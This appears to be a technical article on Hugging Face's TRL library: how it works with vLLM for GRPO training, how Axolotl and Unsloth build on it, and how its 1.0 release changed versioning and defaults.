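Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025), written by developers of colocate mode, compares it with server mode. In the tests with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, server mode used seven GPUs for training and one for vLLM, while colocate mode used all eight for both. The comparison multiplies server mode's throughput by 8/7 to allow for its smaller number of training GPUs.

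| Model | What they varied | Result for colocate mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Batch size | Up to 1.43 times as fast |
| 1.5B | Tensor parallelism | Slower with more splitting |
| 7B | Batch size | Up to 1.35 times as fast |
| 7B | Tensor parallelism | Up to 1.73 times as fast, with more splitting |
| 72B | None | About 1.26 times as fast, with four fewer GPUs |

The 8/7 factor favours server mode, because both set-ups occupied eight GPUs. Without it, the 1.43 would be about 1.63. Giving the server only one GPU works against server mode, because generation is the slow part and colocate mode had eight GPUs for it. An even split like the one in the example above might have narrowed the gap, but the reported results don't include one.

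Memory probably explains the opposite effects of tensor parallelism. At the current default of 24 GB per GPU, two GPUs that each hold a full 7B model have about 18 GB left between them for the KV cache. Splitting one copy across both GPUs leaves about 33 GB, so they can process many more sequences at once. For a 1.5B model, splitting only raises the cache space from 42 to 45 GB, which does not make up for the extra communication.

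The 72B test used Qwen2.5-Math-72B with ZeRO-3, optimizer states in CPU memory and level 2 sleep. The reward curves for the two modes were nearly identical. Both trained models beat the base model on the Math500 benchmark by similar margins. This is expected because colocation changes where the model generates, not the training method.

The authors met three bugs in vLLM along the way:

- Tensor parallelism stopped working in colocated engines from vLLM 0.8.0, until they set the random seed explicitly.
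- After level 2 sleep, vLLM did not restore the model's buffers, which are stored values that are not trained weights. A fix in vLLM now restores them.
- With sleep mode on, the program crashed as it shut down. Training had finished by then, but the bug was still open in June 2025, and the authors held back full support for sleep mode in TRL because of it.

Users reported further problems in the comments under the post. One could not get GRPO to work with FSDP, LoRA and colocated vLLM together, though the same run worked with DeepSpeed in place of FSDP. One of the post's authors replied that he believed TRL's code for loading weights into vLLM then supported only the first version of FSDP.

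### Two probabilities for one token

vLLM and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Floating-point addition gives slightly different results in a different order, and the two programs use different GPU routines. vLLM's routines favour speed, while training code often keeps more values in 32-bit precision.

The GRPO update assumes that the completions come from the model in training. With vLLM they come from a slightly different distribution, which biases the gradient and can make training unstable. TRL corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio

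```
ρ_t = p_trainer(token_t) / p_vLLM(token_t)
    = exp( log p_trainer(token_t) − log p_vLLM(token_t) )
```

Suppose the trainer gives a token a log-probability of −1.0 and vLLM gives it −1.2. The ratio of the trainer's probability to vLLM's is exp(0.2), or about 1.22. vLLM samples this token less often than the trainer's version of the model would, so the loss gives it 22% more weight when it appears. This ratio is separate from the clipped ratio in the GRPO loss, which compares the model before and after an update.

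Very large ratios would let a few tokens dominate the update, so TRL limits them by truncation or masking. Truncation lowers any ratio above a maximum to that maximum, while masking sets it to zero. With a maximum of 3, a token with a ratio of 4 would get a weight of 3 under truncation and be left out under masking. Users can apply either method to single tokens or to whole completions.

Hugging Face's documentation from just after version 1.6 lists `sequence_mask` as the default, with a maximum of 3.0 and no minimum, though some text on the same page still gives truncation as the default. Earlier code on GitHub set the maximum to 2.0. A completion's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If six tokens have a ratio of 1.22 and all the others match exactly, the product is about 3.3, and the trainer drops the whole completion. Differences in opposite directions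 cancel out, but long completions are still more likely to exceed the limit.

The alternative is to make the two programs' results match more closely. MiniMax computed the output layer of its M1 model in 32-bit precision during generation, and TRL has a `cast_lm_head_to_fp32` option for the trainer. vLLM can match a trainer bit for bit with deterministic routines, but these were much slower as of November 2025.

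### From `trl vllm-serve` to `vllm serve`

The server that `trl vllm-serve` starts is TRL's own program built around vLLM, with its own code for receiving weights. Other reinforcement learning libraries wrote similar code. Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, point out that this duplicated work and could tie a library to particular vLLM versions, because the code depended on how vLLM loads weights internally. They added a standard interface to vLLM, with four phases:

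1. `init_weight_transfer_engine` connects the trainer to vLLM's worker processes, once, before training begins.
2. `start_weight_update` prepares the workers to receive weights.
3. `update_weights` transfers them, in one call or in several parts.
4. `finish_weight_update` does any processing that the new weights need, such as converting them to a lower precision.

The interface has changed quickly. In version 0.19.0, vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation covered only the first and third phases. By October 2026, the page covered all four, and a trainer-side class whose `send_weights()` method runs the last three.

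Two of the transfer methods match TRL's two modes. NCCL is for separate GPUs, and CUDA IPC lets two processes on the same GPU share memory. With NCCL, the first training process sends the weights to every vLLM worker. If the model is split across the training GPUs, the other training processes must also take part, because each holds a piece of every tensor. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for very large models, this approach raises peak memory use and requires all the processes to take part at the same time. The paper describes an alternative that lets each worker fetch only the slice of the weights it needs.

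TRL's documentation switched to vLLM's own server between late July 2026, when the stable version was 1.8.0, and early September. The server command from the earlier example becomes:

```bash
CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=0,1,2,3 VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1 \
vllm serve Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B --tensor-parallel-size 4 \
  --weight-transfer-config '{"backend": "nccl"}' \
  --logprobs-mode processed_logprobs \
  --max-logprobs -1
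```

vLLM only opens the weight-transfer addresses to HTTP requests when `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` is set to 1. The `processed_logprobs` option makes vLLM return log-probabilities after it has applied sampling settings such as temperature. The importance ratio needs these values, because they describe the distribution that vLLM actually sampled from. The September guide from Hugging Face no longer mentions `trl vllm-serve`, so the safest course for a script that depends on it is to stay on TRL 1.8.

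### Supported vLLM versions

Each TRL release supports a limited range of vLLM versions:

| Date of the documentation | Supported vLLM versions |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.10.2 only |
| April 2026 | 0.10.2 to 0.17.1 |
| Late July 2026 | 0.16.0 to 0.24.0 |

The first row comes from an older edition of Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* and the second from Mintlify's *vllm integration*. The range has widened, but it also moves quickly. Version 0.15 of vLLM was within it in April and outside it by July.

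A new vLLM version can also make earlier advice obsolete. In late 2025, based on tests with Qwen models on H100s, Hugging Face recommended running models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with one full copy on each of eight GPUs. vLLM 0.14.0 then dropped support for this kind of data parallelism in models that are not mixture-of-experts. According to the July guide, `--data-parallel-size` should stay at 1 for those models.

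Some changes are harder to notice because training still runs. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a post on the vLLM Forums, a user reported worse rewards after an upgrade and suspected changes to vLLM's sampling code. The post does not name TRL, and one user's suspicion is weak evidence, but such changes could affect any trainer that relies on vLLM's log-probabilities.

The requirements of vLLM and transformers can also conflict. Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* describes a trainer that needs vLLM 0.22.0 or later and transformers 5.2.0 or later, which pip won't install together. Users must install vLLM first, then transformers with `--no-deps`, an option that skips the check.

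### Generating and training at the same time

In both server and colocate mode, generation and training take turns. The experimental `AsyncGRPOTrainer` runs them at the same time on separate GPUs. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO*, for version 1.3, describes how the trainer divides the work. A background thread sends prompts to a vLLM server, scores the completions, computes the advantages and puts the results in a queue. The main process takes samples from the queue and updates the model. Every `weight_sync_steps` training steps, it sends the new weights to vLLM.

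Neither side has to wait for the slowest completion in a batch, but the trainer trains on completions that an older version of the model generated. A `max_staleness` setting limits how old they can be. The weights may also change while vLLM is generating a completion. vLLM can abort unfinished completions, wait for them to finish, or pause them and continue after the sync. If it pauses them, a single completion can contain tokens from two versions of the model.

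Asynchronous training also makes it practical to put the trainer and vLLM in different places, where sending all the weights over an ordinary network would be slow. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*, from May 2026, describes a way to send only the weights that have changed. About 99% of 16-bit weights are identical before and after an update because most changes are lost to rounding. GRPOTrainer's default learning rate is 0.000001, and AdamW moves each weight by roughly that amount per step. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so only about one weight in 120 crosses to the next value. Sending only the changed weights reduced each sync for Qwen3-0.6B from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. The trainer uploads the changes to a storage bucket on Hugging Face's site, and vLLM downloads them from there.

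Syncing through the bucket is slower than over a direct connection. According to a proposed addition to TRL's documentation on GitHub, each sync takes a few seconds, and NCCL is about 100 times faster for GPUs on the same machine. AmineDiro's June 2026 pull request, *(WIP) Delta weight sync for AsyncGRPO (sparse patches over an HF Bucket)*, rebuilt the method on vLLM's native interface but was closed.

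LoRA allows a simpler solution, because the base weights never change and vLLM needs to load them only once. In TRL 1.14, from September 2026, `AsyncGRPOTrainer` can send just the adapter to vLLM through shared storage. *vLLM Serving for GRPO Training* describes an adapter sync in Axolotl, a training tool built on TRL. For the 8.4-million-parameter Llama 2 adapter in the earlier LoRA example, each sync would transfer about 17 MB in 16-bit precision, compared with 13 GB for the full model.

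## Version 1.0 and the projects built on TRL

When Hugging Face announced TRL 1.0, it named Axolotl and Unsloth as projects built directly on TRL. Both are open-source fine-tuning tools, with thousands of users between them. Axolotl extends TRL's classes, while Unsloth rewrites their source code, so a new TRL release can break the two projects in different ways.

### Axolotl: a YAML file and subclasses

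Axolotl users describe a run in a YAML file and start it with `axolotl train`. The main settings for a GRPO run look roughly like this:

```yaml
base_model: Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B
adapter: lora
rl: grpo
micro_batch_size: 4
learning_rate: 1e-6
trl:
  use_vllm: true
  vllm_mode: server
  num_generations: 4
  max_completion_length: 512
  reward_funcs: [rewards.correct_answer]
```

In its 2025 versions, Axolotl turns the file into a TRL run in four steps:

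1. It checks the values against a schema.
2. It reads the `rl` key to choose the training method.
3. It translates the settings into the names that TRL and transformers use. `micro_batch_size` becomes `per_device_train_batch_size`, while most entries under `trl` keep their names.
4. It creates an `AxolotlGRPOConfig`, which extends TRL's `GRPOConfig`, and passes it to an `AxolotlGRPOTrainer`, which extends `GRPOTrainer`.

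The subclasses add Axolotl's own optimizers and learning-rate schedules but inherit the GRPO algorithm, so a change to `GRPOTrainer` can affect an Axolotl GRPO run. If the file has no `rl` key, Axolotl runs SFT with a class that extends the transformers `Trainer` directly, so a change to `SFTTrainer` doesn't affect an ordinary Axolotl SFT run.

Axolotl also adds features around TRL, such as LoRA sync, which passes the adapter to vLLM through files on disk. According to Axolotl's documentation, each sync transfers about 40 MB, compared with 1.4 GB or more for the full weights. In 16-bit precision, those sizes correspond to an adapter of about 20 million parameters and a model of only 700 million.

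*Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a set-up for TRL's own adapter sync with several vLLM servers on separate machines. A small proxy signals every server to load each new adapter, and routes each request to the server that already has the start of that conversation in its KV cache.

### Unsloth: rewriting the trainers on import

Unsloth makes LoRA and QLoRA training faster on one or a few GPUs. Users write nearly the same script as for TRL, but they must import Unsloth first:

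```python
import unsloth
from trl import GRPOConfig, GRPOTrainer
```

The first line changes what the second one imports. In its 2025 versions, Unsloth does the following when Python loads it:

1. It finds TRL's trainer classes and reads their source code as text.
2. It edits the text by searching for particular lines and replacing them. For some trainers it swaps whole methods, including GRPO's `compute_loss`.
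3. It writes the result to a folder called `unsloth_compiled_cache`, in files such as `UnslothGRPOTrainer.py`, and imports them.
4. It points the name `trl.GRPOTrainer` at the new class.

If a script imports `GRPOTrainer` before Unsloth, it keeps the original class, and Unsloth prints a warning about the order.

Unsloth also patches the model with its own GPU kernels, most of them written in Triton, for rotary position embeddings, normalization layers, the gated activation in each feed-forward block, and the cross-entropy loss. For LoRA layers, it uses hand-derived gradient formulas, so PyTorch stores fewer intermediate results for the backward pass. Liger's kernels also replace the normalization layers and the loss.

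Unsloth advertises training at about twice the speed with 70% less memory. Daniel Han, one of its founders, published detailed figures on Hugging Face's blog in January 2024. Across 59 QLoRA runs on T4 and A100 GPUs, he reported speeds up to 2.7 times those of transformers 4.36 and up to 74% less memory. Unsloth has credited Hugging Face with some of its benchmarks, but Hugging Face also promotes the integration on TRL's package page, so neither company is a neutral tester. The baseline also predates TRL's chunked loss, although LoRA runs could not use that loss in version 1.7.

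Rewriting source code lets Unsloth change a single line inside a long method, which a subclass can't do without copying the method. But a harmless edit in TRL, such as renaming a local variable, can stop Unsloth's search from finding the code it needs to change. In late 2025, Unsloth's package requirements excluded TRL 0.19.0 and everything after 0.24.0, and Axolotl required one exact TRL version. According to Hugging Face, a breaking change in TRL spread "instantly" to both projects. With version limits like these, a breaking change reaches the projects' developers first, and most users get it only after the developers have adapted their code.

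### What users had to change

TRL's 0.x releases renamed and moved much of what a typical script uses. *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026) lists the release dates. The table's second and third rows give the version in which TRL's developers planned to drop the old form.

| Version | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12.0, November 1, 2024 | `DPOTrainer(model, tokenizer=tok)` | `DPOTrainer(model, processing_class=tok)` |
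| 0.13.0, December 16, 2024 | `SFTTrainer(model, packing=True)` | `SFTTrainer(model, args=SFTConfig(packing=True))` |
| 0.20.0, July 29, 2025 | `SFTConfig(max_seq_length=1024)` | `SFTConfig(max_length=1024)` |
| 0.26.0, December 9, 2025 | `from trl import ORPOTrainer` | `from trl.experimental.orpo import ORPOTrainer` |
| 1.0.0, March 30, 2026 | `GRPOConfig(use_vllm=True)` | `GRPOConfig(use_vllm=True, vllm_mode="server")` |

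The first change reflects support for models that take images as well as text and so need a processor in addition to a tokenizer. According to TRL's release notes for version 0.12, SFTTrainer and DPOTrainer would accept the old name for one more release, which gave users about six weeks to switch.

Unsloth absorbed the first two changes on its users' behalf. Its developers added a function to `unsloth/trainer.py` that wraps each trainer's constructor. For the tokenizer, the edit comes down to two lines:

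```python
if "processing_class" in trainer_params and "tokenizer" in kwargs:
    kwargs["processing_class"] = kwargs.pop("tokenizer")
```

Here `trainer_params` holds the argument names that the installed version of TRL accepts, so the same code works before and after the change. For TRL 0.13 and later, the function also moves settings such as `packing` from the constructor call into a new config object. A notebook from early 2024 can therefore still work with Unsloth when the same code no longer works with TRL alone.

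The move to `trl.experimental` affected the most trainers. According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 0.26.0 moved PPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, GKD, Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO and the trainer for process reward models, which score each step of an answer. BCO had moved one release earlier. TRL showed a warning when a script used the old location, and the maintainers completed the move by version 0.29, about eleven weeks after 0.26.0.

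Because so much had already changed by then, TRL's migration guide from version 0 to version 1 is short. Apart from the vLLM default, it covers two changes. An option for packing examples together was renamed from `"bfd-requeue"` to `"bfd_split"`, and the SFT, DPO and reward trainers no longer remove empty fields from datasets. These fields can appear because table formats such as Parquet give every row the same nested fields, so if one message contains a tool call, a message without one may get an empty `tool_calls` field. From version 1.0, users with affected datasets have to call `remove_none_values` themselves or save the data again in a newer format. Otherwise, a chat template that only checks whether a field exists could format some messages wrongly.

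### A new default for vLLM

The last row of the table differs from the others because the old code still runs. `GRPOConfig(use_vllm=True)` used to connect to a separate vLLM server, but in version 1.0 it starts vLLM inside the training process. If a user has given four GPUs to a server and four to training, as in the earlier example, the server now sits idle while the training GPUs handle both generation and training. Training may be slow or run out of memory, with no error message about the changed setting.

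The maintainers made the change to help beginners. *Change default vllm_mode to "colocate" and add v0→v1 migration guide* (qgallouedec, 2026) describes the separate server as the most common obstacle for new users. A reviewer, albertvillanova, asked for a deprecation period so that people could set the mode explicitly before the default changed. qgallouedec said he had considered one but recommended skipping it, because version 0.29 was the last release before 1.0 and he wanted the final defaults in place from the start. A small release, 0.29.1, did follow ten days after he opened the pull request, but a warning in it would have given users only ten days' notice before version 1.0.

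The small code change set a new default in the config classes for GRPO, RLOO, Online DPO and GOLD (a distillation method). qgallouedec also had to edit several TRL documentation pages and a test that relied on server mode.

Other projects took longer to update their documentation. In August 2026, a code comment on vLLM's *Transformers Reinforcement Learning* page still described `vllm_mode="server"` as the default value that readers could omit. Code copied from the page works correctly as written, but it runs in colocate mode if the reader removes that line.

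### The stable and experimental contract

With version 1.0, Hugging Face explicitly committed to keeping part of TRL stable. This stable API follows semantic versioning. In a version number such as 1.4.2, the last number changes for bug fixes, the middle one for additions that keep existing code working, and the first only when a release breaks existing code. The experimental API, under `trl.experimental`, has no such guarantee, and anything in it can change or disappear in any release without notice.

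At launch, the stable part included the trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models, RLOO and GRPO, along with close variants. The maintainers justify the split by saying that researchers publish new methods faster than anyone can test them. They argue that TRL would become irrelevant within months if it left out immature methods, but that putting them all in the stable API would break other projects each time a method turned out badly.

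The maintainers decide whether a method becomes stable by weighing how many people use it against how much work it takes to maintain. Age alone isn't enough. A popular method can qualify even if it takes a lot of work, and a less popular one can qualify if its code stays close to that of an existing trainer. Hugging Face hasn't published a threshold for either measure, so outsiders can't predict from the rule alone which methods will be promoted.

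Semantic versioning protects Axolotl better than Unsloth. It covers public names, arguments and behaviour, which Axolotl relies on when it fills in a `GRPOConfig`. Unsloth replaces text in the source code inside TRL's methods, which semantic versioning does not cover, so a release can break those replacements while remaining compatible for ordinary users.

It is hard to measure how many people use TRL, because Hugging Face's figure of 3 million downloads a month counts installations. Automated tests may reinstall TRL every time a developer changes some code, and installing Axolotl also downloads TRL. One package index reports 2.43 million downloads of TRL in one month and lists 47 packages that depend on it.

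Download counts can be misleading, as the March comparison of post-training libraries shows. LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 stars on GitHub, almost four times as many as TRL, but only 25,600 monthly downloads from PyPI, Python's package index, less than 1% of TRL's total. Many of its users probably install it from GitHub, and PyPI's figures don't include those installs. LLaMA-Factory also uses TRL for some of its methods, including KTO and PPO. TRL was the only one of the nine libraries to get full marks for semantic versioning, but Hugging Face was rating its own library, on the day it announced the versioning policy. The package information for version 1.0.0 still classed TRL as "Pre-Alpha".

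### The contract in practice

TRL's releases became more frequent after version 1.0. From version 0.12.0 to 0.29.0, a new minor version appeared about every four weeks. Version 1.14 was out by September 10, 2026, at most 164 days after version 1.0, for an average of one minor version every 12 days. This pace is compatible with semantic versioning, but it gives projects that patch TRL's internals more versions to test.

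Two trainers had become stable by version 1.11. One was KTOTrainer, which the maintainers had named in March as a candidate. Its import path has changed twice:

```python
from trl import KTOTrainer                    # before December 2025
from trl.experimental.kto import KTOTrainer   # from version 0.26
from trl import KTOTrainer                    # by version 1.11
```

The other was DistillationTrainer, which trains a small model to match the token probabilities of a larger one. It was still experimental in version 1.6, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation Trainer* documentation, and was not among the candidates that the maintainers named in March. GKD, an older distillation trainer that was among those candidates, was still experimental. Hugging Face's mid-2026 list has 7 stable trainers and 10 experimental ones. The library's count of more than 75 methods is much higher because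 one trainer can offer many variants. GRPOTrainer, for example, uses a different loss function when the user sets `loss_type="cispo"`.

Moving a trainer out of `trl.experimental` can change more than its import path. The example in Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* loads `DistillationTrainer` from `trl.experimental` and sets `use_teacher_server=True` so that the large model runs on a separate server. In the newer documentation for Hugging Face's asynchronous version, `DistillationTrainer` loads the large model locally, and there is a separate `ServerDistillationTrainer` class. Anyone reusing the older example will probably have to switch classes.

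The stable API's record up to version 1.12 looks good, although the evidence is limited. All five trainers from the March list kept their names and their stable status. The short example scripts for SFT, GRPO, DPO and reward models on Hugging Face's package page for version 1.11 match those for version 1.0.0, apart from a corrected model name. But these scripts set very few options, so they would not reveal a change to a less common argument.

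Some upgrades within the 1.x series still require work because the range of supported vLLM versions keeps changing and because of the switch away from `trl vllm-serve`. Semantic versioning doesn't normally treat a change in supported dependencies as a breaking change, but removing a command would be one if the command belongs to the stable API.

The old packing option, `"bfd-requeue"`, is a clearer test. According to the migration guide, TRL will accept it for "a few versions" and then remove it. Under strict semantic versioning, that removal has to wait for version 2.0, but the guide doesn't mention a major release. While reviewing the vLLM change, albertvillanova wrote that the maintainers would "try to avoid" breaking changes in the 1.x series and suggested a changelog for any that proved unavoidable. Three weeks later, Hugging Face announced a stronger commitment.
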